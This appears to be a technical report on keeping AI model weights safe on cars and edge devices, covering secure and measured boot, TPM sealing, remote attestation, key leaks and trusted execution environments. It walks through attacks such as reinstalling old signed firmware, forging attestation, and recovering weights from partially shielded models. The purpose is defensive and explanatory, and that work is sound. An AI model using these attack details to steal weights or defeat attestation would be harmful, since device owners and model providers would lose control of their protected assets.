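Suppose version 5 of a bootloader has a security flaw and the manufacturer fixes it in version 6. Version 5 still has a valid signature, so an attacker with access to the storage can reinstall it and exploit the flaw. Rollback protection prevents this. The signed part of each release contains a version number, and the device stores the lowest number it will accept. Once that minimum is 6, the boot code rejects version 5 despite its valid signature.

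It must be impossible to lower the minimum version. Medam and Bruce describe storing it in either a counter in tamper-resistant memory or a row of fuses. Fuses are simple but run out. If each increase uses one fuse, a chip with 32 fuses allows 32 increases over the life of a car, which Medam and Bruce put at 10 to 20 years. Manufacturers also have to decide when to raise the minimum, because if they raise it before the new version has proved reliable, they cannot return the car to the old one when something goes wrong.

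NVIDIA's Jetson Thor supports 16 signing keys, and the manufacturer can revoke the first 15 if they leak. The fuses hold a single hash covering the whole set, so the manufacturer has to create any spare keys before programming the fuses. NVIDIA suggests generating all 16 at the start, but one of its sample configurations contains only one key. A company that copied the sample unchanged would have no spare if that key leaked. Revocation also requires a separate fuse setting.

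Woltjen and colleagues report that the owner of a Raspberry Pi 4 cannot replace the public signing key or set a minimum bootloader version. Once secure boot is on, the board rejects official bootloaders that predate the feature but accepts every later one, including any with a known flaw. They suggest using a separate signing key for each device or customer so that a leaked key affects fewer devices.

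### Secrets tied to one chip and its software

A PCR value describes the software but does not identify the device, since a thousand cars with the same software can have the same value. The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) ties the two together, and it does not need a TPM. Each chip contains a unique device secret, usually abbreviated UDS. As MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026), in *Mjolnir*, explain, the chip combines this secret with a measurement of the firmware to derive a new secret, the compound device identifier (CDI). In simplified form:

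CDI = F(UDS, H(firmware))

F is a one-way function, so someone who learns the CDI cannot work back to the UDS. Two cars with the same firmware get different CDIs because their device secrets differ. Changing a car's firmware also changes its CDI. Software derives further keys from the CDI, so modified firmware cannot obtain the approved version's keys or produce the signatures a server expects from them. The boot code has to block access to the UDS before it starts the firmware, because otherwise the firmware could calculate the CDI of any other version. A legitimate update also changes the CDI, so the manufacturer has to plan how its servers will recognise the car afterwards.

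A factory can write the UDS into fuses, but somebody with enough equipment might read them. Some chips avoid storing the secret by using a physically unclonable function (PUF), which derives it from small manufacturing differences between chips. SRAM, a common type of memory, is a convenient source of these differences. When an SRAM cell receives power, it settles at 0 or 1, and the differences make most cells favour one value. The pattern across thousands of cells varies from chip to chip but is nearly the same each time a given chip starts.

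A single wrong bit in a key makes decryption fail. Temperature and ageing cause some cells to flip, so the chip has to correct the errors before it uses the pattern. Medam and Bruce mention this need as a tradeoff for keeping fewer keys in memory. Suriyanarayanan and Iacob propose SRAM-based keys for the AI computers in automated cars. While such a chip is off, it holds no finished key for a thief to read. The key exists while the chip is using it, however, so a PUF alone does not stop an attacker who measures the chip during operation.

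### What the check costs

Simple control units in cars have to start within 50 to 100 milliseconds, according to *A Runtime Decentralized Attestation and Coordinated Repair Framework for Securing Automotive ECUs* (2026), which concludes that checking a whole firmware image generally takes longer. *Flexible In-NAND Cryptographic Processing for Secure Flash Storage* (2025) reports that verifying a 10-megabyte image took more than 100 milliseconds with every signature method tested, largely because of the time spent loading and hashing it. If the time grew in proportion to size, a 10-gigabyte model would take more than a minute and a half.

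One workaround is to check the firmware when the driver switches the car off, so that the car can start without delay the next morning. This is safe only if nobody can change the storage between the check and the start. That is difficult to guarantee for a device that an attacker can open, especially overnight, when the car is parked on the street and an attacker has the most time.

Signatures designed to withstand quantum computers add to the delay on small chips. *Benchmarking NIST-Standardised ML-KEM and ML-DSA on ARM Cortex-M0+* (2026) measured 44 to 120 milliseconds for a single signature check, depending on the security level, on a microcontroller running at 125 megahertz. That alone could take up all the time a control unit has to start. A chip with a cryptographic accelerator may check signatures much faster, but a manufacturer has to choose the accelerator years before it knows which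 signatures the car will need late in its service life.

The added time matters less on a computer that runs Linux. *PDRIMA* (2025) added measurements to OP-TEE, a small operating system that runs in a protected region of an Arm processor. Loading a 51-kilobyte program into the protected region took 63 milliseconds without measurement, 80 with it, and 88 when the system also compared the hash with an approved value. For programs of up to about 248 kilobytes, measurement alone increased loading time by roughly 22 to 28 per cent, and measurement with comparison by 35 to 40 per cent. Most such programs load only once per start, so the delay is not repeated while the device runs. A few hundredths of a second per program would hardly matter on Lacko and Švenda's virtual Fedora Linux system, which took more than 20 seconds to start.

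### Accelerators and approved flaws

Even a correctly designed check covers only some of the code in the device. Graphics cards, storage drives and network adapters have their own processors and firmware, and some can read the computer's main memory directly. The Jetson boot process authenticates several firmware components inside the chip, but a plug-in accelerator has its own firmware. A device could therefore run an approved kernel while altered accelerator firmware changes the model's results.

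The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) is a standard for authenticating components. *A UEFI System with SPDM to Protect Against Unauthorized Device Connections* (2026) describes a prototype that uses it to check PCIe and USB devices during startup. The prototype needed 8 per cent more processor time and 13 per cent more instructions. These figures are provisional because the researchers found no suitable SPDM hardware on sale and still plan to build some for an accurate test. Authentication helps only if it covers the component's current firmware, since a genuine accelerator can run altered code.

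The check also accepts approved software that contains flaws. In 2025 the security company Binarly found a faulty startup module signed by Microsoft. Many computers trust the signing key by default because it also signs a program that Linux needs to start with secure boot. An attacker could use the module to bypass secure boot on any device that trusts the key, as Matrosov and Pagani explain in *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* (2025). The usual remedy is a list of forbidden hashes, but devices need the current list. Matrosov and Pagani found that one official copy had lacked hashes of known dangerous modules for more than six months.

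The root of trust can have flaws too. MacDonald and colleagues used AI agents to examine three open-source root-of-trust projects, Caliptra, OpenTitan and OpenPRoT. The projects' maintainers confirmed 64 previously unknown security-relevant bugs. Some are missing safeguards that matter only if an attacker has some further ability, such as physical access. Manufacturers can correct bugs in updatable firmware, but a bug in the boot ROM or the circuit design stays in every chip already sold.

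### When the signing key is no longer secret

Secure boot depends on the manufacturer keeping its private key secret. In June 2026 the programmer Eric McDonald reported on his blog, Juniper Spring, that the entertainment system of his 2021 Honda Civic accepted software signed with an Android test key. The Android Open Source Project publishes these keys for development, and its page *Sign builds for release* warns that anybody can sign software with them. Someone with access to the car's USB port could therefore install their own software with a signature the car accepts. McDonald calls this the "EvilValet" attack, after a parking attendant who has the car for an evening.

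Before this discovery, McDonald had installed unofficial software that might have added the test key to his own car. But he also found the test signature on a European Honda update that he had never modified, and he considers it highly likely that all the updates use it. Hackaday's *Honda Civics and Installing Software with Android Test Keys* (2026) relayed the discovery without testing another car. The discovery concerns the entertainment system and provides no evidence about the computers that control driving. Schneier on Security's *Hyundai Uses Example Keys for Encryption System* (2022) recounts a similar mistake in an earlier Hyundai entertainment system, where a developer found that the keys came from public programming examples.

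The largest documented cases involve PCs and servers. Several concern Intel Boot Guard, which verifies the first firmware on computers with Intel processors. Binarly's *PKfail* (2024) describes a different failure, in which manufacturers left a supplier's test key in finished products. The table combines Binarly's figures with those of Matrosov and Pagani.

| Year | What happened | Known reach |
|---|---|---|
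| 2022 | A GitHub user published Lenovo firmware files with five private Boot Guard keys | 47 products from Lenovo, Supermicro and Intel, including those affected by another key in the files |
| 2023 | A ransomware gang published files stolen from MSI, with four private Boot Guard keys | 116 MSI devices |
| 2024 | Binarly found test keys, some marked "DO NOT TRUST", in finished products; one private key had leaked in a file with a four-character password | Almost 900 devices |
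| 2025 | Clevo included two private Boot Guard keys in a firmware update package | 15 firmware images for Gigabyte devices |

Replacing the test keys has worked fairly well. By May 2025, Matrosov and Pagani had found no affected device released that year. The Boot Guard leaks are harder to repair because the hash that identifies the approved key is in the hardware. Clevo reportedly withdrew the package containing its keys, but as of October 2025 it had announced no remedy, according to CERT Coordination Center's *Clevo UEFI firmware embedded BootGuard keys compromising Clevo's implementation of BootGuard* (2025). An attacker who can write to an affected computer's firmware storage can install malicious firmware that Boot Guard accepts.

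Measured boot gives some protection against a stolen signing key. A malicious kernel signed with that key still has a different hash from the approved kernel, so a verifier that compares exact measurements will detect it, while one that checks only for the manufacturer's signature will not. Even exact comparison fails if the stolen key lets the attacker replace the program that makes the first measurement, because the replacement can report the approved hashes. On an Arm device that starts measuring in its second bootloader, a thief who obtains the key that signs this bootloader can therefore defeat both secure boot and measured boot.

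## Releasing the model only to a system that passes

A TPM can record that a malicious kernel has loaded, but it does not stop the kernel from running. The record protects the AI model only if the device cannot use the model without the right record. The third premise is that the manufacturer or owner can set this up. The usual method is to encrypt the stored model and withhold its key until the startup measurements have been checked and accepted. The device's own TPM can do the check, which is called sealing, or a remote computer can do it after receiving a signed report, which is called remote attestation.

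### Sealing a key to the approved software

Only the TPM that sealed a secret can decrypt it, and only when its release conditions are met, as *Hello Again* (2026) explains in a study of Windows sign-in PINs. A TPM handles only small secrets, so a manufacturer would seal the model's decryption key and keep the encrypted model in ordinary storage.

The TPM stores the conditions with the sealed key as a single hash, the policy digest. To request the key, software opens a policy session. The TPM then reads the chosen PCRs, hashes their values into a new digest, and returns the key only if this digest equals the stored one. In the earlier toy example, the approved startup left the register at 73 and the altered kernel left it at 3. A key sealed to 73 would stay locked after the altered startup, even though the attacker has the device, the sealed key and the encrypted model.

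BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows, works this way when used without a PIN. According to *Not Discrete Enough* (2026), the TPM seals the disk key to PCR 7, which records the secure boot settings, and to PCR 11, which must still have its initial value. Windows extends PCR 11 as soon as it has the key, so programs that run later cannot obtain the key until the next restart. A program that loads an AI model could likewise extend a PCR as soon as it has the model's key.

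Automatic release allows a factory gateway to restart by itself, but Röckl, Wagenhäuser and Müller point out in *Veto* that it also allows a thief to start a stolen device as often as they like. The device still runs the approved software, so the TPM releases the key, and the thief has unlimited time to look for a flaw in the running system. A policy can also require a PIN and limit wrong guesses, but then somebody has to be present at every startup.

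SEC-TPM, SecEdge's firmware TPM, also decrypts on the device. The Trusted Computing Group, of which SecEdge is a member, reports that the product already protects AI models during training and development. The group gives no measurements and does not say whether a modified operating system would prevent decryption.

### Why an update breaks the seal

A new kernel has a new hash whether it comes from the manufacturer or an attacker, and the TPM cannot distinguish the two. *Securing Network-Booting Linux Systems at the Example of bwLehrpool and bwForCluster NEMO* (2024) warns that a key sealed to fixed values may become inaccessible after a kernel update, and that administrators would then have to set it up again from scratch. Repeating that setup, already a nuisance in a computer room, would be impractical for 100,000 cars.

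Kernel updates are not the only cause. The table shows what some of the registers cover on a computer with UEFI firmware, according to Arch Linux's *systemd-cryptenroll*, the manual of a tool that seals disk keys.

| PCR | What it records | Ordinary event that changes it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Firmware code | Firmware update |
| 1 | Hardware configuration | Replacing the processor or memory |
| 4 | Bootloader | Bootloader update |
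| 5 | Partition table | Adding or removing a partition |
| 7 | Secure boot state and certificates | Switching secure boot on or off, or changing the certificates |
| 11 | Kernel and initial file system | Kernel update |

If the manufacturer seals the key to PCR 1, the gateway may lose access to its model when a technician replaces a faulty memory module. The manual advises against PCRs 0 and 2 for similar reasons and recommends PCR 7 instead, because certificates normally stay the same when the software changes. But a key sealed to PCR 7 alone is available to every release with an accepted signature, including old ones with known flaws.

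A signed policy lets the manufacturer update the software without resealing the model's key, while the TPM still checks exact measurements. The manufacturer seals the model's key to a public signing key instead of to fixed PCR values, and supplies a small signed file of expected values with each software release. At startup the TPM checks the file's signature, compares the PCRs with the expected values, and returns the model's key only if the signature is valid and the values match.

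However, the old files remain valid. *Dropping pcr-oracle in user space Full Disk Encryption* (Planas, 2026) describes how an attacker can exploit this on openSUSE, a Linux distribution. The attacker copies a kernel and its signed file, waits until somebody publishes a flaw in that kernel, and puts both back. Signed bootloaders have the same rollback problem. openSUSE now prefers to store the current policy in the TPM's permanent memory, where each update replaces it. This requires a TPM that supports a feature introduced in the specification in 2016, and not every device has such a TPM.

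### How a distant verifier decides

Remote attestation takes the decision away from the device. In RFC 9334, Birkholz and colleagues name the roles involved, and one of their examples is a manufacturer that wants to hide a machine-learning model even from the customer who bought the device. For an inspection camera in a factory, the roles could be as follows:

- The attester is the camera, which produces evidence about its own software.
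- The verifier is a server that compares this evidence with approved values.
- The relying party is the key server, which holds the model's key and acts on the verifier's result.
- The reference value provider, probably the camera's manufacturer, supplies the approved measurements.
- The endorser, such as the TPM's manufacturer, vouches for the hardware that produces the evidence.

One company can fill several of these roles, and the verifier and key server can be the same machine. When several companies are involved, they have to agree on who controls what. In NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, a reference design for running proprietary models on customers' servers, the model's provider sets the release conditions, and a separate key-release authority holds the reference values and enforces the conditions. The server's operator can switch the server off but should be unable to read the weights.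 NVIDIA says the design does not protect against physical attacks or side channels, so it is weak evidence that the same arrangement would work on a captured device.

The verifier must also confirm that the TPM is genuine. Each TPM has an endorsement key, for which its manufacturer can issue a certificate. According to *Peacock* (2026), a design for monitoring firmware, the TPM cannot sign startup reports with this key, so it uses a separate attestation key. *PRA-TLS* (2026) explains that the endorsement key lets the verifier confirm that the attestation key belongs to a genuine TPM. In *Peacock*'s method, the verifier sends an encrypted secret that only the genuine TPM can decrypt.

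The exchange for the camera then has six steps:

1. **Identity.** The verifier confirms that the attestation key belongs to a genuine TPM, and that this TPM is in one of the factory's cameras.
2. **Challenge.** The verifier sends a nonce, an unpredictable number that it uses only once.
3. **Quote.** The TPM signs its PCR values together with the nonce. The camera sends this signed report, or quote, along with its event log.
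4. **Comparison.** The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, recalculates the PCR values from the log, and compares the log's entries with the reference values.
5. **Result.** The verifier signs a result with an expiry time, and the key server checks it against its own rules.
6. **Release.** The key server encrypts the model's key so that only this camera's TPM can decrypt it.

The identity check should verify the TPM's certificate and confirm that the device is on the factory's list of its own devices. Birkholz and colleagues note that an endorsement may show only that a device comes from a particular manufacturer. A genuine camera from a surplus dealer would also have a valid certificate.

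The result can reach the key server in two ways. In the passport model, the camera receives the result and presents it to the key server. In the background-check model, the camera gives its evidence to the key server, which forwards it to the verifier and receives the result. Microsoft's *Attestation* guide applies both models to a server that stores secrets. In both, the server checks that the result is authentic, comes from a trusted verifier, and has not expired or been revoked. The passport model lets a camera use one result with several servers, while the background-check model involves the verifier each time.

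### A camera restarts with a modified kernel

Suppose a contractor's technician installs a modified kernel on the inspection camera. The kernel works normally except that it saves a copy of the decrypted model to a hidden file. When he restarts the camera, the unmodified bootloader measures the new kernel, and the toy register ends at 3 instead of 73.

With local sealing, the TPM withholds the key and the technician is left with an encrypted model. With remote attestation, the verifier sends a new nonce, say 5821, and the TPM signs the values 3 and 5821. If the camera sends this quote and the true log, the verifier finds a kernel that is not on its list and refuses approval. The technician might therefore try to cheat:

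| What the technician tries | Why he does not get the key | Step that prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| Runs a software TPM on his laptop, which signs any value he likes | The TPM has no valid manufacturer's certificate | Identity |
| Sends last week's quote, when the register held 73 | The quote contains last week's nonce | Challenge |
| Changes 3 to 73 in the new quote | The signature no longer matches | Quote |
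| Edits the log to show the approved kernel | The log now gives 73, but the signed value is 3 | Comparison |
| Presents an approval from last month | The approval has expired | Result |
| Forwards the challenge to an unmodified camera and returns its quote | Only the other camera's TPM can decrypt the key | Release |

He could also start the approved kernel, pass the check, and restart with the modified kernel before he sends the encrypted key to the TPM. The manufacturer can prevent this by combining the two methods, so that the TPM will use its decryption key only while the PCRs have their approved values.

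*Tessera* (2026), a design for delivering encrypted weights to edge accelerators, has a similar restriction. The developer encrypts the model's key and the hash of the approved application together, using one device's public key. A protected region of that device's chip decrypts them and checks that the program requesting the model matches the hash. As a result, only the approved application on that device can use the key.

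The technician succeeds if he can replace the code that makes the first measurement, extract a private key from the TPM, or intercept the model's key after the TPM has decrypted it.

### Choosing between the two

The choice depends largely on whether the device has a reliable connection and whether the manufacturer wants to be able to disable it if it is stolen.

| | Local sealing | Remote attestation |
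|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The TPM, under a policy set in advance | A verifier, under rules its owner can change at any time |
| Connection at startup | Unnecessary | Necessary, unless an earlier approval is still valid |
| Stolen device with approved software | Continues to receive the key | The server can refuse further keys |
| Software update | Requires a new seal or a signed policy | Requires new reference values on the server |

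Röckl and colleagues combined local and remote secrets in a 2023 prototype for Armv8 processors. It protects an encrypted disk, but a manufacturer could store an AI model on that disk. The device calculates the disk key *K* as

*K* = H(*T* ‖ *L*)

where *T* is a token from the operator's server and *L* is a secret derived from the device's hardware. At each startup, the device sends a signed request with a hash of its startup software, a boot counter and a nonce. The server returns the token if the software is current. If the software is out of date, the server sends an error that starts an update. After a reported theft it sends nothing. A thief who later discovers a flaw in the chip's boot code still cannot calculate *K*, because *T* is not on the device. Sealing alone does not offer this protection.

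The method slowed encryption and startup only slightly. The prototype encrypted 219 mebibytes a second, about 1.3 per cent slower than ordinary Linux encryption at 221. Fetching the token added 1.24 seconds to startup on a local network and 1.25 seconds over the internet. The researchers estimate a total delay of about 1.3 seconds, including the time needed to isolate the network software. A chip shortage kept them from getting an expansion card, so they measured the parts on two different boards. They also used a fixed number in the program in place of a hardware secret. The figures are therefore a reasonable estimate for the method, but they don't come from testing a finished device.

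The device does not start without a connection. Röckl and colleagues accept this for telecommunications equipment, where another node can take over, but they acknowledge that the method does not suit every deployment. A car in an underground garage may have no signal, and its driver has no backup car. Anyone able to block the signal could also keep the car's AI system from starting.

More recent designs release models in a similar way. In *Amulet* (2025), a protected region of the user's device attests itself to the provider's server. After approval, the device downloads the encrypted weights, and the protected region decrypts them with a key derived from the attestation process.

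### How old the evidence may be

A correct report may describe a state that no longer exists. Birkholz and colleagues give three ways to establish how recent a report is. A device can sign a timestamp, but many protected processor regions have no clock of their own and cannot trust the one outside. A nonce avoids the need for a clock but requires an extra message. A central server can also regularly send a new identifier to all devices, which include the latest one in their reports, but an attacker who delays these identifiers can make an old report appear current.

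A nonce proves that the TPM signed the report recently, but the measurements in the report may be much older. Startup measurements date from the last restart, which for a factory gateway may have been eight months ago. If an attacker has taken over the running kernel since then, the startup registers will not have changed.

Linux can continue measuring after startup with its Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), which hashes programs and other files as the system uses them and extends the hashes into PCR 10. Keylime, an open-source attestation system, uses these measurements to check machines repeatedly. Vaccaro, Bravi and Lioy (2026) adapted Keylime's device software for embedded computers with firmware TPMs, as they describe in *Integration of Post-Quantum Cryptography in the Keylime Agent for Quantum-Safe Remote Attestation*. They point out that a compromise can go undetected until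 the next check, so slow checks give an attacker more time. IMA does not record code that an attacker injects directly into memory.

In tests by Vaccaro and colleagues, a quote took 0.72 seconds with ML-DSA-87, a signature method designed to resist quantum computers. It took the same time with the older RSA method, but only 0.28 seconds with ECDSA, another current method. The researchers conclude that the new signatures add no overhead, which is true compared with RSA but not with ECDSA. ML-DSA-87 signatures are also larger, at 4,627 bytes compared with 64 bytes for ECDSA. The tests ran on an emulated Arm board on a laptop, so times on a real device could be quite different.

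When a vehicle is waiting for a decision, evidence of a computer's integrity may be too old after only a few seconds. *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (Nikou, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) studies an ambulance that asks a roadside computer for a green light. The roadside computer must have passed a recent integrity check, because a compromised computer could grant any request. It must also decide before the ambulance arrives, which leaves at most five seconds if the ambulance is 100 metres away and travelling at 20 metres a second.

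Nikou and colleagues combined a driving simulator with a real microcontroller and a roadside computer with a TPM. They required the evidence to be no older than the time available for the decision. In the five-second case, the system would therefore refuse a request if the last check was six seconds old, even if nothing was wrong. The system reports whether it refused because of failed integrity, old evidence or a late decision. In a calculation that ignored security delays, every combination of distance, speed and evidence age was acceptable. With the measured delays, only three quarters were acceptable, and the rest failed because the evidence was too old.

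Changing the interval between checks, within the range the verifier allowed, had about as much effect as making the decisions five times slower, and an operator can change that interval without buying new hardware. However, the result depends on the strict age limit, and Nikou and colleagues say a fixed limit would be equally legitimate. The experiment concerned permission to act, but a server that releases a model also has to decide how old a report it will accept.

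### Release as a renewable lease

A device can change after it receives the model, so Microsoft recommends treating release as a renewable lease. The device must keep providing fresh evidence of its state, and the lease ends when that evidence no longer matches the approved state. For example, a car might receive a key valid for seven days and renew it each time it connects.

The length of the lease is a compromise. With a seven-day lease, a car left in an underground garage for two weeks cannot use its model until it reconnects. A 30-day lease avoids this but may give a thief a month with a working model. The manufacturer could use a short lease for functions the car can do without and a longer one for those it needs to drive safely.

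Ending a lease is also harder than refusing to renew it. The approved software can delete the key when the lease expires, but it cannot delete a copy that an attacker has already made. A thief may turn back the device's clock to keep the lease from expiring, particularly if the protected region has no clock of its own. The manufacturer could instead limit the number of startups, using a protected counter like the one in the 2023 prototype, but a device that stays on would not reach the limit.

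Microsoft says that devices without a connection must verify and enforce the rules locally. Risky AI operations should wait until the hardware can protect the assets and provide acceptable evidence. Sealing can supply part of this local check, but a disconnected device still cannot receive its owner's report that it was stolen.

A factory with an isolated network could run its own verifier, but the factory's owner would then control the server that decides whether the owner's devices may use the manufacturer's model. Birkholz and colleagues suggest that a verifier can first attest itself to the party that relies on it. The manufacturer could therefore check the factory's verifier before entrusting it with keys, and the factory might need to connect only that machine outside the network for occasional renewals.

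A car's control units could check one another. *A Runtime Decentralized Attestation and Coordinated Repair Framework for Securing Automotive ECUs* describes such a system, DACER, in which a protected region in each control unit checks randomly chosen parts of that unit's firmware. Other units in the same group regularly request the result, which is much smaller than the firmware. Any unit can act as a verifier, so the check still works if one fails.

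DACER detects malware and does not itself release AI models, but a car maker could require a passing result from it before releasing one. Those results are less trustworthy if an attacker has opened the car's computers, because the protected regions in each group share a key and the design assumes that attackers cannot break into those regions. An attacker who extracted the key from one unit might be able to forge results for the others in its group.

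### An approved computer can load the wrong model

Even a fresh and accurate report about the operating system doesn't show how the model was made. Microsoft therefore separates attestation, which covers the runtime and the platform underneath it, from provenance, which covers the components, including the model's weights. Provenance shows who built each component, what they built it from, and how.

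Attestation and provenance each leave a gap when used alone. If someone tampers with the inspection model before the manufacturer signs it, so that it accepts parts with a certain scratch, a camera with an approved kernel will still pass attestation and run the faulty model. If the technician instead installs a genuine model on a camera with a modified kernel, the model's provenance is valid, but the kernel can copy the weights or change the results.

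Microsoft wants the verifier to require both before releasing anything. Microsoft also extends attestation to the computer that built the model, which must provide evidence of its own state. So must any earlier build system, until the chain reaches hardware that the verifier accepts. An ordinary signature may show that a model came from the manufacturer, but not whether the build computer was in an approved state. Even a complete chain does not make the contents safe, and Microsoft acknowledges this for data with a verified origin.

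*Secure Tiny Machine Learning on Edge Devices* (2025) tested a modest version of this separation on a 250-megahertz microcontroller. The device produces two signed statements, or tokens. One describes the platform and is signed with the chip maker's key. The other describes the model, including its version and hash, and is signed by the device maker or another party. The model token contains a hash of the platform token, so an attacker cannot combine a platform token from an uncompromised device with a model token from another.

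In the simplest case, the two tokens took 27.8 milliseconds to produce and occupied 1,084 bytes. One run of an anomaly-detection model takes about 15 to 20 milliseconds on a comparable microcontroller, so an occasional check would cause little delay. But that case uses a hash of the model stored on the device during manufacture. To detect a later change to the model, the device has to calculate the hash again. With a fresh hash and a full description of the model's structure, attestation took up to six times as long as one run of the model. The description also enlarged the model token to 9,468 bytes, or 4,218 bytes if numbers replaced the text labels.

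Neither token proves that the device used the model correctly afterwards. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) makes the same point about remote attestation in general and describes an additional proof for small devices. The device issues this proof only after a particular function has finished running in response to a fresh challenge. The verifier accepts the function's output only with a valid proof, which ties that output to one execution of the approved code.

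## Protecting the model while it runs

Sealing and remote attestation control whether a device gets the model's key, but they don't protect the model after that. The device must decrypt the weights to use them, so a readable copy stays in memory for as long as the model runs. The operating system can read that memory, and even if it passed every check at startup, it may have a flaw that an attacker can exploit later.

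### Between the check and the use

A check shows the state of a device at one moment, but somebody relies on the device later. Security engineers call this gap "time of check to time of use", or TOCTOU. Repeated checks can still miss malware that is present only between them. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon, 2020) gives the example of sensors that measure electricity use in a city. Malware replaces a sensor's program, reports false readings, and restores the original program just before the next check. It does not need to know the schedule, because it can erase itself when the verifier's request arrives.

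A small circuit can record when the program memory last changed. Software cannot alter the record, and the device includes it in its attestation report. If the verifier approved a sensor on Monday and the record shows an unexpected change on Tuesday, the verifier has reason to distrust Tuesday's readings, even if the program is correct again on Wednesday. The circuit suits microcontrollers with about 64 kilobytes of memory. It detects changes but does not prevent them, and it misses attacks that leave the program intact but make its instructions run in the wrong order.

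Detecting an intrusion lets the operator discard readings that a saboteur has falsified, but it does little against theft, because a thief who has already copied the weights still has them. The model therefore needs to run in memory that the operating system cannot read, even if an attacker has taken over the operating system.

### A region closed to the operating system

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor region that the ordinary operating system can neither read nor change. Unlike a TPM, which carries out only a fixed set of commands and so cannot run a neural network, a TEE can run almost any program that fits, including a firmware TPM. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, attribute this flexibility to the TEE's place on the main chip.

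A TEE's place inside the main processor is also a weakness, because it usually shares its silicon and power supply with the rest of the processor. It mainly defends against other software, whereas engineers build a tamper-resistant chip, such as a discrete TPM, to withstand someone who opens or measures it. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* repeats a company's claim that hardware enclaves, another name for TEEs, are "tamper-proof against physical access". But Oesch and colleagues write that TEEs provide no isolation against attacks that exploit the physics of the chip.

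### TrustZone and its successors

*DarkneTZ* (Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2020) describes Arm's TrustZone as the most widely used TEE in edge devices. TrustZone divides a chip into a Normal World, which contains the operating system and applications, and a much smaller Secure World. An extra bit on every memory access indicates which world the access comes from, and the hardware blocks the Normal World from secure memory. TrustZone-M, a version for microcontrollers, lets the Normal World call the Secure World only at fixed entry points.

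Everything in the Secure World of such a microcontroller shares the same protection, so if the manufacturer puts a large AI library there, a bug in the library may also expose the device's keys. Newer designs separate programs from one another. *TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains that Intel's SGX protects part of one program's memory, while AMD's SEV, Intel's TDX and Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) protect an entire virtual machine. NVIDIA's Hopper graphics processors (GPUs) also have a protected mode. According to *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026), Hopper and CCA are beginning to make it possible to protect entire large models while they run.

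Hopper, however, is designed for data centres. An H100, one of the Hopper GPUs, cost about 30,000 dollars in June 2024, more than 15 times as much as a high-end gaming card. *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by NVIDIA employees, reports that existing embedded GPU platforms such as the company's Jetson Orin lack the hardware for a GPU TEE. That rules out a GPU TEE on the existing computers in one robot and factory family, but other vehicle and industrial chips may differ. CCA, which RAND lists among commercial products, is an architecture that a chip maker has to build into a chip before a car can use it. A car maker who reads "TEE" on a data sheet still has to find out how much memory the TEE has and whether it includes the accelerator.

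### Too little memory and an accelerator outside

Secure memory is often too small to hold a whole model. The board that Mo and colleagues used in 2020 had 16 mebibytes of secure memory, 14 of them for applications, while the ready-made image models they tested took up between 4 and 159 megabytes. Microcontrollers have the same problem on a smaller scale, with tens of kilobytes of secure memory.

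The accelerator usually belongs to the Normal World, so a model that stays entirely inside the TEE has to run on the main processor. Li and colleagues put the slowdown at up to 50 times. A model that takes 20 milliseconds per frame on a GPU could then take one second, which is far too slow for emergency braking.

*TZ-LLM* (2025) brings the accelerator into TrustZone. Its secure memory grows and shrinks with demand, and TrustZone's secure and normal worlds take turns using the accelerator. Most other designs leave the accelerator outside and divide the work between it and the protected environment, so their designers must decide what an attacker may see.

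### Some layers inside, the rest outside

Mo and colleagues put a model's last layers in the TEE. An application in the Normal World runs the earlier layers and places the result in shared memory. A program in the Secure World decrypts the remaining layers, runs them and returns the prediction.

The last layers were chosen because they reveal the most to membership inference, an attack that works out whether a particular image was in the training data. With only the output layer hidden, the attack did no better than guessing. That might be enough for a company that trained its model on photographs of its employees, but not for one worried about model theft, because a thief can still read all the other layers.

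Li and colleagues examined how much those readable layers help a thief who also downloads a public model. Developers often train a public model further on their own data, so the private model resembles one that anyone can obtain. The researchers used this resemblance to attack one design from each of five families of partitioned models. The stolen copies were 3.85 to 4.56 times as accurate as copies made from a fully shielded model. Copies of an unprotected model were 4.57 times as accurate, so the weakest partitions gave almost no protection.

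Training spreads private information through all the weights, so splitting the model afterward cannot isolate that information. TEESlice therefore splits the model before training. The developer takes a public model as the backbone, attaches small private pieces called slices, and trains the slices on the private data. An automatic procedure then shrinks the slices as far as possible without losing too much accuracy. The slices run in the TEE and the backbone runs on the GPU, where an attacker sees only what was already public.

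The researchers found no discernible loss of accuracy, and the backbone did not help their attacks. But the developer has to train the model this way from the start, so the method cannot protect a model that is already trained. Li and colleagues also exclude physical attacks on the TEE, arguing that "the cost may not be worth the gain". This is doubtful for a model that every car in a fleet shares, because a thief has to break only one TEE.

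### Checking an accelerator that nobody trusts

Dividing a model also exposes the numbers that pass between its parts. Suppose the TEE protects one layer that calculates *y* = *Wx*, where *x* has *n* numbers, and an attacker can see both *x* and *y*. After collecting *n* linearly independent inputs and their outputs, the attacker can calculate the secret weights as *W* = *YX*⁻¹, where the columns of *X* and *Y* are those inputs and outputs. The TEE therefore has to disguise what it sends, and must also detect false results from the accelerator.

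Tramèr and Boneh (2018), in *Slalom*, solved both problems for cloud servers. Their TEE sends all the matrix multiplications to an untrusted GPU and does the remaining work itself, about 1.5 per cent of the computation in one common image model. It checks the GPU's answers with a method that Freivalds published in 1977. If the TEE needs the product *AB* and the GPU returns *C*, the TEE chooses a random vector *s* and tests whether

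*Cs* = *A*(*Bs*)

For *n* × *n* matrices, this takes 3*n*² multiplications, compared with *n*³ to compute the product the ordinary way. When *n* = 1,000, that is three million instead of a billion.

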